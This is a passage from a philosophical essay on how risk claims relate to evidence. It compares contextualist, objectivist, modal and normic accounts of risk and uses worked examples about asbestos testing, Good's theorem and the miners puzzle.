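Relativity to evidence differs from subjectivism, the view that a risk is whatever someone takes it to be. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, points out that no subjective probability of an event is the "true" one. If risk were subjective, the householder's 30% and her brother-in-law's 2% could both be right, even though they rest on the same survey. Contextualists reject this. As Smith puts it, risk can still be objective in the sense that nobody's opinions determine how much risk a body of evidence gives to a proposition.

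A speaker can also reasonably misjudge what her own evidence supports. After her negative result, the householder could easily mistake the test's 10% miss rate for the risk of asbestos, and her claim that the risk is 10% would be false. If her claim is about her own evidence, only misjudging that evidence can make it false, so finding asbestos in the wall would not.

All this assumes that there is a fact about how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition, and some philosophers doubt that there is. If two equally reasonable people could start from different prior probabilities, they could share all their evidence and still give different risk estimates. A risk would then be relative to those priors as well as to the evidence. This problem can be serious for an event without close precedents, though it hardly arises for a coin toss.

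### The double-headed coin

Smith doesn't think the speaker's evidence alone determines whether a risk claim is true. Suppose the coin has heads on both sides and neither A nor B knows it. A says, as before, that there is a high risk it landed tails. This can sound false, since a coin without a tails side can't land tails. But A's evidence is the same as when the coin was fair, so something outside his evidence must have made the claim false.

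Smith calls this a *semi-objective* reading. On this reading, the risk is relative to A's evidence together with "certain significant facts about the world", here the fact that the coin has two heads. A can still make a true claim about his own evidence. If someone tells him that the coin could be double-headed, he can agree and add that there is still a high risk that it's fair and landed tails. Nobody would object, even though the coin does have two heads. He can also rule out the semi-objective reading by starting with "given my current evidence".

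On Smith's view, whether the risk event has happened never counts as evidence. If it did, "there's a low risk of asbestos in the wall" would imply that there is no asbestos in the wall. But low-risk events do sometimes happen, so Smith's argument against the modal account would apply to contextualism too.

But this restriction isn't enough to pick out the right facts. The fact that the coin has two heads settles that it didn't land tails as surely as looking at it would. So the rule can't exclude every fact that settles the outcome, because it would then exclude the fact in Smith's own example. And if some facts that settle the outcome count, there has to be a reason why others, such as the exact speed and spin of a fair coin, don't.

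One option is to count only facts that someone could have discovered in time. A could have asked to see both sides of the coin, but he couldn't have measured its spin. The semi-objective reading would then still be relative to evidence, but to more evidence than A has. This rule doesn't cover every case, however. O'Sullivan and Mace imagine an asteroid heading for Earth when nobody has any evidence that it exists or that similar ones have hit Earth before. They think the risk of a collision is in one sense high, and that judgement doesn't seem to depend on whether a telescope could have found the asteroid.

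Another option is that facts count if they correct something the speaker took for granted. When A first speaks, he assumes that the coin has a tails side, and his judgement that the risk is high depends on that assumption. Once someone has mentioned double-headed coins, he no longer takes this for granted, which would explain why his second remark sounds true. How the coin landed doesn't count, because A assumed nothing about it.

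This rule also gives a sensible result for the householder's wall. Suppose the laboratory mixed up two samples, so that her letter describes someone else's wall. She reads it, assumes it is about her wall, and says that the risk is now about 4%. If we correct that assumption, the risk given the rest of her evidence is still 30%, so it is natural to say that she was wrong about the risk. We can say so without knowing whether her wall contains asbestos.

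The semi-objective reading is a partial concession to objectivism, because a speaker who reasons perfectly from her evidence can now make a false claim about a risk due to a fact she had no way of knowing. Smith accepts that this is closer to how Pritchard separates a true risk judgement from a reasonable one. In Pritchard's example of the eyewitness prone to colour hallucinations, a contextualist can now agree that the risk of a wrong verdict was high all along.

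The semi-objective reading falls short of objectivism because the speaker's evidence still partly determines the risk. If the rule about assumptions is right, which further facts count also depends on the speaker's assumptions. Two people can therefore give different figures for the same event and both be right. The reading is also more useful to onlookers than to A, who has to decide and can't take account of a fact he doesn't know.

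### Comparing bodies of evidence

A risk claim is relative to the speaker's evidence by default, but the context could make it relative to someone else's. Suppose the leader of a children's camp is deciding whether to allow swimming in a lake that might contain harmful algae. She says "the risk is low", and everyone at the camp takes "low" to mean less than 5%.

She knows only that the water looks clear. Out of 1,000 lakes that look clear at this time of year, 20 contain the algae. The cook has also seen dead fish on the shore. Of the 1,000 lakes, 100 have dead fish on the shore, and 8 of those contain the algae. The assistant has noticed that rain is washing fertiliser into the water from the fields above. This happens at 150 of the lakes, and 12 of those contain the algae. Fifteen lakes have both dead fish and fertiliser, and 6 of those contain the algae.

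The council tested the lake this morning, found no algae and would tell anyone who phoned. Its test misses the algae one time in twenty and never gives a false alarm. Suppose a reasonable camp leader would have noticed the rain and the fields but might not have walked along the shore.

| Whose evidence counts | What it includes | Risk of algae | Is "the risk is low" true? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The leader's | Clear water | 2% | Yes |
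| A reasonable leader's | Clear water, fertiliser | 8% | No |
| The staff's, pooled | Clear water, fertiliser, dead fish | 40% | No |
| What due effort would have found | All of these and the council's test | About 3% | Yes |

The cook's evidence and the assistant's each support a risk of 8%, but together they support 40%. Adding the council's test lowers the figure to below 5%, so more evidence can either raise or lower the risk. None of the four figures depends on whether the lake contains the algae.

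If the leader has to decide now and can't ask anyone, she can only use her own evidence. Pooled evidence is the natural choice when the staff are deciding together. Once the cook and the assistant have told the leader what they know, her own evidence supports 40% as well. Until then, she can't use the rule "let the children swim if the risk is low on what your staff know between them" to decide whether to let them swim, though it gives her a reason to ask the staff.

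According to Rowe, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the size of a risk depends on the evidence a reasonable person would use to estimate it, which can include objective probabilities where they are available. Oberdiek adds that the description of a risk should be justifiable both to the person who imposes it and to the potential victim, which stops the person imposing it from playing it down. Likewise, the camp leader can't make the risk low by failing to notice the weather.

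This standard works well for deciding whether someone is to blame. Even Grossi, who defends an objective notion of risk, accepts that people often use an evidence-relative notion for praise and blame. It would be unfair to blame someone for living in a house with asbestos in the wall if their evidence didn't point to it.

The reasonable-person standard works less well for judging how much danger someone was in. In one of Rowe's cases, a woman points a revolver at a man on a park bench, who hasn't noticed her, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that the gun has one bullet and five empty chambers, but the cartridge she loaded is a blank. By that standard, the risk of shooting him was one in six, while the objective chance was zero. Rowe argues that the one in six risk can't itself harm the man because it exists only in the woman's mind. Saying it exists only in her mind is too strong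 if the evidence would have persuaded any reasonable person, but her evidence about the gun still has no effect on him. The one in six risk is relevant to how badly she behaved. If he asks afterwards how close he came to being shot, the semi-objective answer, which takes the blank into account, seems better.

If risk is relative to the evidence someone could have found with due effort, that effort also needs a limit. With unlimited effort, the leader could find out whether the algae are in the lake, and the risk would always be either 100% or zero, the same problem that made siding with B unattractive. So how much effort is due has to depend on what is at stake and how hard it is to find out more. Most people would expect the leader to make a phone call before letting children swim, but not to order a private laboratory analysis of every bay. Two people could agree on all the evidence and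 still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about how much checking the leader ought to have done.

### Do A and B disagree?

A common objection to contextualism is that it makes disagreements disappear. If A is talking about A's evidence and B about B's, they don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". But it would be natural for B to tell A, "No, there's no risk of that, I saw it land heads," and this sounds like disagreement.

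One answer is that B, who knows the coin didn't land tails, is saying "no" to A's worry that it did, rather than to the claim about risk. Similarly, if someone says "I'm afraid we've missed the train" and a friend replies "No, we haven't", the friend is not denying that the speaker is afraid.

Another answer is that the relevant evidence in a conversation is whatever the people in it know between them. What B saw is then part of that evidence, so A's claim was false and B really does contradict it. But then it's hard to see how A was entitled to make the claim, since he didn't know what B had seen. People often say something is risky even when they suspect someone present knows more. This answer also doesn't help with people outside the conversation. Suppose a stranger watching on a camera sees the coin land heads and mutters that A is wrong. Her evidence isn't part of what A and B know between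 them.

Cases like the stranger's are one reason to consider assessment relativism, the view that the truth of A's claim depends on the evidence of whoever is assessing it. *Relativism and Retraction* discusses a related pattern, in which people whose perspective has changed no longer find their earlier assertions true.

A contextualist could also accept that A and B don't disagree about the risk. When B tells A what he saw, A accepts that there is nothing to worry about, without defending his earlier judgement or accusing B of bad reasoning. The householder and her brother-in-law, by contrast, have seen the same survey. When she says 30% and he says 2%, each can argue that the other has misunderstood it. Contextualism counts this as a real disagreement because both claims are about the same evidence.

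Together with the point about B's "no", this accounts for most ordinary conversations. The stranger's remark is harder to explain. She might only mean that A is wrong to worry. But if she means that his risk claim is false, she isn't right on either the speaker's-evidence reading or the semi-objective one, because she knows how the coin landed but doesn't know of any mistake in A's assumptions about it.

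### The normic account

So far, how high a risk is relative to some evidence has depended on how probable that evidence makes the risk event. On the normic account, it depends instead on how abnormal the event would be. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone who says "that's not normal" when her lights start to flicker. She means that there must be some explanation, such as a fault in the wiring, and not just that flickering is rare.

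The definition has the same form as the modal one, with normality in place of closeness:

The risk of P is greater than the risk of Q if and only if, among the worlds that fit the evidence, the most normal ones where P is true are more normal than the most normal ones where Q is true.

Abnormal things happen, so the actual world doesn't have to be one of the most normal worlds. The householder can therefore judge that the normic risk of asbestos is low without first deciding that her wall is free of it.

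Evidence matters as much for normic risk as it does for probability. In an example from O'Sullivan and Mace, someone who knows she is lactose-intolerant has eaten a cheese sandwich. On her evidence, a stomach ache tonight would need no special explanation, so the normic risk of one is high. The risk is still high if, unknown to her, the cheese was vegan and lactose-free. It also doesn't depend on anyone's curiosity, since an event can need an explanation even if nobody wants one.

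Ebert and colleagues think the normic account makes better sense of what they call *checklist reasoning*. For example, someone worries about being late for a meeting, and a friend points out that she could only be late if her car broke down or she got stuck in traffic. The car has just been serviced and the roads are quiet, so the risk of each is low, and the friend concludes that the risk of her being late is low too. This reasoning is valid on the normic account. Any world in which she is late is one where the car breaks down or traffic delays her, so her being late can't be more normal than both.

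If risk is probability, the reasoning is invalid, because small probabilities add up. In a criminal trial for theft, for example, a court typically needs proof that the defendant took the property, meant to deprive the owner of it permanently and had no permission, and it applies the standard of proof to each element separately. If each element has an independent 4% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing, and that the defendant is therefore innocent, is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. Ebert and colleagues don't claim that this proves the normic account, since the legal practice might need reform, but it gives a lawyer who wants to defend the practice a reason to consider normic risk. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) brings normic risk into decision theory to model risks small enough to ignore.

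On the normic account, as on the modal one, the bomb with the billion-to-one lottery is as risky as Bomb 1, because one set of winning numbers is as normal as another. This is partly why Ebert and colleagues keep probabilistic risk alongside normic risk.

### What the concept of risk is for

O'Sullivan and Mace try to explain why there would be more than one notion of risk by asking what people need the concept for, then working out what it would have to be like to meet that need. People who have the concept of danger but not of risk might have to cross a river. They could either walk three times as far to cross upstream or try a nearer crossing that melting snow may have flooded. Neither route is dangerous, since at worst they would have to turn back, but they would still need a way to weigh the certainty of a longer walk against the chance of having to turn back. O'Sullivan and Mace suggest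 that the concept of risk exists to guide decisions like this, so that people can avoid bad outcomes when they are uncertain.

Their main example is a woman who is deciding whether to run a marathon. She worries about a fatal cardiac arrest, which in most such cases results from an undetected heart condition. The modal account can't help her, because the risk depends on whether she has such a condition, which she doesn't know. A medical review found between 0.6 and 1.9 sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 runners, but O'Sullivan and Mace think this is of limited use to her. The rate varies between groups (another review found 0.90 cardiac arrests per 100,000 men and 0.16 per 100,000 women), and most people couldn't calculate it for someone with exactly her characteristics. They also find such figures impersonal, since she could be one of the unlucky few. But she can easily see that her death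 would call for a special explanation, because she has no sign of heart trouble, and so the normic risk is low.

A city council deciding whether to hold the marathon is in a different position. Each runner's death would be abnormal, and since checklist reasoning is valid for normic risk, it would also be abnormal for at least one runner to die. But if each of 10,000 runners has a one in 100,000 probability of dying, there is about a 10% probability that at least one will die. The council needs to know this to decide how many defibrillators to buy.

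O'Sullivan and Mace conclude that normic risk is at the core of the concept of risk, and is used when individuals make single decisions for themselves. They place probabilistic risk at the periphery, used when someone is trying to reduce harm across many people or occasions. Modal risk is at the outer periphery in their account, used when people want to talk about risk independently of anyone's evidence, as with the unseen asteroid.

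The claim that different purposes call for different notions of risk is more convincing than the division between the runner and the council. The runner can learn something from "about one in 100,000" without an exact calculation. The complaint that probabilities are impersonal also applies more to frequencies than to evidential probability, because the probability that *she* will die, given her evidence, is about her. She also faces small risks throughout her life, and if she ignores each one because the harm would be abnormal, they can add up for her as they do for the council.

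In O'Sullivan and Mace's own variation on the case, the runner learns that one of her parents has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited heart condition, so there is a 50% probability that she has it too. Her death in the race would no longer call for a special explanation, and O'Sullivan and Mace say she should now regard running as reasonably high-risk. Their illustrative figures imply that about one in 2,000 runners with the condition would die, so her own probability of dying is about one in 4,000. That is 25 times the ordinary rate, which is a good reason to see a doctor before the race. But the normic account doesn't distinguish a risk 25 times the ordinary rate from one 2,500 times the ordinary rate, and she might decide differently in the two cases.

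Their proposal about what the concept is for helps explain why the speaker's evidence is the usual default. People can only base a decision on the evidence they have at the time, and in everyday life the person asking about a risk is often the one who has to act on it. When a doctor advises the runner or an official advises the council, the speaker isn't the one deciding. The adviser then has to pass on the relevant evidence, or at least a figure based on it, because the runner can't act on a test result that only her doctor has seen.

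## What does it mean to minimise a risk?

Before drilling, the householder can pay a contractor to replace the old board in her wall, or she can send a sample to a laboratory and read the result. Replacing the board seems to lower the risk, while by reading the result she seems only to learn how high it is. Objectivists can easily explain the difference, because replacing the board changes the wall and reading the result doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the relation between risk and uncertainty, in part, to the relation between truth and belief. On that comparison, learning about a risk doesn't change it.

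Contextualists seem unable to make this distinction. If the risk is relative to her evidence, a negative result lowers it from 30% to about 4%, so she has apparently made her house safer by opening an envelope. A positive result raises the risk to 88.5%, but she could then burn the letter and take a pill that erases her memory of the last hour. Her evidence would support 30% again, and she would have cut the risk by about two thirds. Anyone who wanted to keep risks low would therefore have a reason to cancel inspections, leave the post unopened and forget bad news. The *ignorance objection* is that if contextualism implies such terrible advice, it doesn't describe what people try to minimise.

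Objectivism also has a problem here. If risk is chance, the chance that there is asbestos in the wall has been 0 or 1 for fifty years. Replacing the board then lowers the risk only if the board contained asbestos, so for seven in ten walls like hers, the contractor doesn't lower the risk at all. But most people would say that replacing a suspect board reduces a risk even if the board later turns out to have been asbestos-free.

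### Comparing actions on the same evidence

The contextualist's best answer is that the objection relies on comparing probabilities based on different evidence, which nobody should do when choosing between actions. When the householder considers burning the letter, her evidence includes the positive result. If drilling into asbestos always does harm, then on her present evidence drilling has an 88.5% probability of causing harm, whether she keeps the letter or burns and forgets it. Replacing the board first would reduce that probability to practically zero.

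This also lets contextualists distinguish removing a danger from finding out about it. Replacing the board makes harm less probable even if she then acts as she would have anyway, whereas a test does so only if she would act differently depending on the result. If she is going to drill whatever result the letter contains, the probability of harm is 30% with or without it.

In ordinary speech, we don't usually say that new evidence has lowered a risk. If a woman has a letter by Thursday saying that a wall tested negative for asbestos, it would sound odd for her to say "the risk has fallen since Monday", as if someone had been working on the wall. Given what she knows by Thursday, asbestos was no more probable on Monday than it is now. But a doctor might well tell a patient that a clear scan has lowered her risk of cancer.

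Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out a condition for regarding a coming change of belief as learning. Supposing that your later probability for something will be a certain figure, your present probability for it should be that figure too. Waiting for the laboratory meets this condition, but taking the memory pill doesn't, because even supposing that she will later put the risk at 30%, she now puts it at 88.5%. When a change meets the condition, the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how probable each is, equals the present estimate. So if she expects a procedure to lower her estimate on average, she shouldn't regard it as learning.

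Holding the evidence fixed works less well when someone arranges never to get the letter. For example, a landlord might be allowed to let a flat only if the risk of asbestos is below 5% on his evidence. His building is newer than the householder's, and his evidence supports a risk of 4%. If he used the same laboratory test, he would have an 8.4% probability of a positive result, which would raise his estimate to about 43% and stop him from letting the flat. A negative result would lower it to 0.4%, but he can already let the flat at 4%. His average estimate is 4% whether he tests or not, but the rule depends only on whether his estimate is below 5%, so he has a reason to stay ignorant. His tenants have a reason to want the test. Out of 1,000 such flats, 40 contain asbestos, and landlords would let all 40 without tests but only four with them.

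One reply is to include the evidence the landlord ought to have. That works if the council has a report that he has avoided reading. It works less well if nobody has done the test, because there is then no result to include. Contextualists can still criticise him for relying on the 4%, but they are then criticising his conduct, and the obvious remedy is a rule that requires the test.

### What the test is worth

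These replies treat minimising a risk as choosing between actions. The householder uses her estimate to choose whether to drill, and a lower estimate isn't one of her options. Suppose drilling is worth 10 to her if there is no asbestos and −100 if there is, while not drilling is worth 0. She should then drill only if the probability of asbestos is below 10/110, or about 9.1%.

Without a test, drilling has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = 7 − 30 = −23, so she does not drill. If she tests first, she drills only after a negative result. Of 1,000 walls like hers, 665 are clean and test negative, and 30 contain asbestos but test negative. The expected value of testing first is therefore 0.665 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.65 − 3 = 3.65.

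| Plan | Expected value | Probability of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never drill | 0 | 0% |
| Drill without testing | −23 | 30% |
| Test, and drill only if negative | 3.65 | 3% |
| Test, and drill whatever the result | −23 | 30% |

Testing raises the probability of harm from 0 to 3% for the householder, who wouldn't have drilled without a test, but lowers it from 30% to 3% for someone who would have drilled anyway. The average estimate after the test is 30% for both.

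If minimising the risk meant only making harm as improbable as possible, she should never test and never drill. Few people want that. She would accept a 3% risk to get her shelf up, and the test makes the shelf worth the risk. She should pay up to 3.65 for it. If a contractor would replace the board for less than 6.35, she should do that instead, because she could then drill safely and gain more than the 3.65 the test is worth.

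Her brother-in-law, who puts the probability of asbestos at 2%, would drill without a test and expects 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 from doing so. Even by his own figures, testing first is worth more, at 9.11, because a positive result would raise his estimate to about 27%, which is enough to stop him from drilling.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a problem, close to the ignorance objection, for the view that probability is a relation between a proposition and a body of evidence, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you want to bet on a horse called Eclipse. The probability that he wins given only that the champion jockey is riding him differs from the probability given everything you know about the race. On this view both probabilities are correct, so it is unclear why you should prefer to base your bet on the one that uses more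 evidence.

The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that a rational person who can get relevant evidence for free before making a decision never does worse, in expectation, by getting it first. The proof is easy to follow with the wall. Split the expected value of each action according to the test result:

| | Negative result | Positive result | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
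| Drill | 3.65 | −26.65 | −23 |
| Don't drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who decides without looking has to pick a row and accept its total, and the best total is 0. Someone who looks first can pick the best entry in each column, which gives 3.65 + 0. Picking column by column can't do worse than picking a single row, because one could always pick the same row every time. If f(j, k) is the entry for action j and result k, the theorem comes down to this:

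Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal if one action is best whatever the test result. For example, if her loss from drilling into asbestos were more than about 222, she would leave the wall alone even after a negative result, so the test would be worth nothing.

The theorem also explains why a test can be worth having even when she can't expect it to lower her estimate. At 30%, her best option is to leave the wall alone, which is worth 0. The test will move her estimate to either 4.3% or 88.5%. At 4.3%, drilling is worth about 5.25. At 88.5%, she can still leave the wall alone for 0, so she is no worse off than she was without the test.

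Ayer asked about evidence people already have, whereas Good's proof is about evidence they could gather. Good replied that the evidence we have is a kind of record, and consulting a record is an observation. The same applies to a letter in the householder's drawer. Reading it takes no effort and might change what she does, so by her own judgement she would lose something by burning it unread. Good's proof used a person's own degrees of belief, but the inequality also holds for evidential probabilities, so a contextualist can use those instead.

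The idea predates Good's note. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Hosiasson considered a series of bets and showed that if a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, having more information never lowers her actual winnings. For example, if a builder had 1,000 walls like the householder's and the results came out in the proportions given, he would gain 665 × 10 − 30 × 100 = 3,650 by testing them all, and nothing by leaving them all alone.

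Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, stress that looking first is better only in expectation, since the information may mislead. The householder has only one wall, and if it is one of the 30 that contain asbestos but test negative, she loses 100 that she would have kept by not testing.

### When looking first is a mistake

Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" has to exclude every kind of sacrifice, including time and missed opportunities. Looking also mustn't alter what is being examined. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he has already lit it to check. Chipping a sample off the wall would raise the same problem if it released asbestos dust.

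The theorem also assumes that the person will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best action. If she knows that she panics at any official letter and would tear down the wall even after a negative result, she can't count on the test to help her.

Good's theorem also assumes that learning the answer doesn't change what the actions are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, the novel is no longer worth reading. Similarly, if a landlord is liable for asbestos only when he knows about it, the knowledge itself makes letting the flat worse for him. The theorem therefore gives him no reason to test. If his tenants want him to test, they need a law that makes him liable whether or not he knows.

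Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is an unmarked clock with a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Your eyesight lets you place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so your evidence favours "even" although the number is odd. If the hand points at an even number, your evidence favours "odd". Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if you win. You would sensibly buy neither bet before looking, but after looking you would always buy the losing one. You know this in advance, so you shouldn't look.

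The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you knew you had learned "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this, and argue only that Good's theorem isn't a platitude if it depends on the answer. In place of "look before you leap", they recommend making your action depend on the answer to a question. The difficulty doesn't arise for a laboratory letter that reads "positive" or "negative".

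The theorem also needs exact probabilities. If the householder learned from the survey only that the risk was between 10% and 60%, she would need a decision theory that works with ranges. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that on plausible theories of this kind, free evidence isn't always worth taking.

Finally, the theorem depends on how one calculates expected value. Skyrms shows that it fails in *evidential decision theory*, which values an action by how good things probably are given that one does it, even if the action doesn't cause them. In Newcomb's problem, a tester has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a visible thousand. Suppose she offers to let you look inside first, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. Once you have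 looked, you will take both the box and the thousand whatever you see, and people who do that usually find the box empty. An evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse to look, even though looking can't change what is in the box.

### The miners

So far, a contextualist can explain what the householder should do. Objectivists have a harder time with a case that goes back to Donald Regan and Derek Parfit and was made well known by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the evidence doesn't favour either. Flood water is rising, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft.

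| Deaths if we... | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---:|---:|
| block A | 0 | 10 |
| block B | 10 | 0 |
| block neither | 1 | 1 |

Blocking neither shaft seems clearly right, because it leads to one death, while blocking either shaft leads to five expected deaths. Yet everyone knows it isn't in fact the best action, since blocking the correct shaft would save all ten.

The miners' location is settled, so blocking one of the two shafts has no chance of killing anyone. Someone who tried to choose the action with the lowest objective risk would therefore never leave both shafts open. The rescuers know that leaving both open isn't the action with the lowest actual risk, and they are right to do it anyway. Pritchard's distinction between the actual risk and a reasonable assessment of it does little to explain this, because the rescuers aren't making a reasonable mistake about which action that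 is.

An objectivist can get the right answer by averaging over the possibilities, but the decision is then based on an evidence-relative figure. If the rescuers block A, there will be either 0 or 10 deaths, and the average is 5 only because these outcomes are equally probable on the rescuers' evidence.

Pruss (2011), in *The Miner Puzzle*, sets out five claims that all seem true:

1. All ten miners are in shaft A, or all ten are in shaft B.
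2. If A is where they are, then A is the shaft we should block.
3. If B is where they are, then B is the shaft we should block.
4. Blocking A isn't what we should do.
5. Blocking B isn't what we should do either.

These contradict one another if *modus ponens* (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q") is valid. Kolodny and MacFarlane take the case as a counterexample to the rule. A less drastic response is that "should" changes meaning, referring to what is in fact best in claims 2 and 3 but to what is best on the evidence in claims 4 and 5.

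Risk claims work in much the same way. "If the miners are in A, there's no risk in blocking A" sounds true, and so does the matching sentence about B. Yet on the rescuers' evidence, blocking either shaft carries a 50% risk of killing everyone. Contextualists can say that the "if" clause adds a supposition to the evidence, just as a conditional probability does. It doesn't follow that blocking A is free of risk on the evidence the rescuers have.

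The case also shows that "minimise the risk" is incomplete until someone names the risk event. If the event is that at least one miner dies, blocking neither shaft gives it a probability of 100% and blocking A gives it a probability of 50%. If the event is that a particular miner dies, and nobody knows who is lowest in the shaft, blocking neither gives it a probability of 10% and blocking one gives it a probability of 50%. The usual verdict, that neither shaft should be blocked, depends on caring about how many miners die.

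If a passer-by saw the miners go into A, she should tell the rescuers, who should then block A. Her information would save a life, even though the rescuers had made the right choice without it.

### Layered safeguards

Pritchard thinks the modal account gives better practical guidance than probability in one important area. Suppose a nuclear power station has a safety system that is very unlikely to fail, but nothing else would prevent a disaster if it did. Pritchard compares this to a lottery because the failure, however improbable, could easily happen, so the risk may still be high. A second system that starts when the first fails makes a disaster more remote as well as less probable, because more has to go wrong. He advises putting such safeguards in place and investigating anything that might make a disaster less remote than people suppose, such as unusual weather or earthquakes.

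Anyone who measures risk by probability will usually want the second system too. If each system fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. The two accounts disagree only if the alternative is a single system that fails once in a million demands. The layered design is then safer on the modal account, but the two designs are equally risky on the probabilistic account.

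Many engineers would choose the layered design, and they could do so without measuring distance between worlds. A failure rate of one in a thousand is much easier to check than one in a million, so the claim about the single system is more likely to be wrong. But two systems often share a weakness. If a flood disables both of them once in 10,000 demands, the layered design fails about a hundred times as often as the calculation suggested. Pritchard's question about how much would have to go wrong is a good way to notice the flood, which a good probability estimate would also include.

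### Closeness and normality as guides to decision

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a draft paper hosted by the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that neither the modal account nor the normic account, on which risk depends on how normal an outcome would be, belongs in a theory of how to decide. One of its arguments is that both accounts demand too much information. Estimating a probability requires knowing how likely an outcome is. Judging how close or how normal the outcome is also requires ranking it against other possibilities, and judging closeness requires knowing what the actual world is like. This argument is right about cases with good records, like the survey of walls, but less convincing about the power station, where an engineer may find it easier to list what would have to fail than to put a probability on it.

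Another argument against the modal account is that it makes the risk of a technology transforming the world low by definition, because the transformed world would be very unlike the present one. But radical changes are sometimes to be expected, as the histories of electricity and the car show. The paper adds that people who worry about existential risk from AI would hardly accept that the risk is low just because the outcome would be so different.

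Pritchard has a reply to this argument. He measures distance by how much would have to change *for the event to happen*, and a small change can have enormous results. The bomb that depends on a lottery would kill a great many people, yet he counts its explosion as close because only a few balls have to fall differently. A nuclear war that started with one false alarm could be close in the same way. The argument works only if distance includes the aftermath, and Pritchard's examples suggest that it doesn't.

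The paper's other main argument is harder to answer. Suppose two possible harms, A and B, are equally probable and equally severe, but B is more remote and less normal. On the modal and normic accounts, B is the smaller risk. Now let B\* be a slightly more severe version of B. If the difference is small enough, B\* still counts as a smaller risk than A, so someone who chooses the smaller risk will choose B\*. Suppose both have a probability of 1%, and that A does 100 units of harm and B\* does 110. Over a thousand such choices, always choosing B\* would lead to about 1,100 units of harm instead of 1,000.

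A defender could use closeness or normality only to break ties between harms with the same probability and severity. B\* would then lose to A, as it should. But every decision in which something was at stake would depend only on probability and severity.

The normic account might still help people decide which risks to ignore. Under *de minimis* risk management, regulators disregard any risk below a low threshold. According to Ebert and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to adopt this approach explicitly, in the 1960s. Like checklist reasoning, it is consistent if the risks are normic but not if they are probabilities, since many probabilities below the threshold can add up to one above it. Even on the normic account, though, a regulator who ignored every such risk would do nothing about their combined probability, which the city council needed to know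 before its marathon.

Ignoring low normic risks also takes no account of how bad the outcome would be. After a negative result, asbestos in the householder's wall would arguably need a special explanation, such as a badly placed sample, so its normic risk is low. If drilling into asbestos has a value of −100, she can ignore that risk and drill, which agrees with the expected-value calculation. If the value is −1,000, the expected value of testing and drilling after a negative result falls to 6.65 − 30 = −23.35. She should then leave the wall alone, even though the normic risk of asbestos is the same.

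## If new evidence changes the estimate, was the earlier one wrong?

On Monday the householder put the risk of asbestos at 30%, and on Thursday, after the negative test, she put it at about 4%. She could now *retract* Monday's figure, taking it back as a claim that should no longer stand. Or she could *update* it, replacing it because her evidence has changed, without saying that it was mistaken. Which she should do depends partly on why her estimate changed.

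### Five reasons for changing an estimate

Suppose instead that the householder said last week that the risk was low, meaning under 5%, and has now changed her mind. Nobody has touched the wall, so the risk hasn't changed because of building work. She might have any of these reasons:

1. An arithmetical or method error. The survey found asbestos in 30% of comparable walls, and she copied this into her notes as 3%.
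2. A false item of evidence. She relied on a letter reporting a negative test, but the laboratory had mixed up two samples and the result belonged to another wall.
3. A misjudgement of what the evidence supported. She relied on a survey that found asbestos in 2% of houses from the 1990s, although she knew that hers dated from the 1970s.
4. New evidence. Her wall tested negative, which supported a risk of 4.3%, but a second test has come back positive. If the two tests err independently, her evidence now supports about 45%.
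5. The outcome. Her wall tested negative, but a plumber has since opened it and found asbestos.

The table shows whether the householder's earlier claim now counts as false on each account. The semi-objective reading adds to her evidence any facts that correct what she took for granted. Under assessment relativism, the relevant evidence is that of whoever is assessing the claim, in this case the householder after she has changed her mind.

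| Reason for the change | Objectivism | Contextualism, speaker's evidence | Semi-objective reading | Assessment relativism | Was she at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical or method error | Depends on the wall | False | False | False | Usually |
| False item of evidence | Depends on the wall | True | False | False | Only if she should have checked |
| Misjudged evidence | Depends on the wall | False | False | False | Often |
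| New evidence | Depends on the wall | True | True | False | No |
| Outcome known | False | True | True | False | No |

For an objectivist, whether the claim was false doesn't depend on why the estimate changed. If the householder miscopied the survey but the wall is clean, "the risk is low" may have been true by luck. Contextualists call a claim false when the speaker mishandled her evidence. The mixed-up letter is harder to classify, because her evidence included a letter addressed to her that reported a negative result, and her claim was true on that evidence. It becomes false only if one corrects her assumption that the letter was about her wall.

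The accounts differ most about how the outcome bears on the earlier risk. Grossi describes a lottery in which Yen mortgages her house to buy all but one of the tickets, and the remaining ticket wins. Grossi judges that Yen's risk of losing the house was extremely high, whereas a contextualist can say that it was tiny on the evidence before the draw. If a friend had told Yen beforehand that she would almost certainly win, she could regret listening, but she couldn't fairly accuse the friend of getting the odds wrong.

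### Taking back "might"

Contextualism has trouble explaining why people who learn something new often say "I was wrong", even when they reasoned well from what they knew. Philosophers of language have studied this mostly with "might" and "probably", not with "risk".

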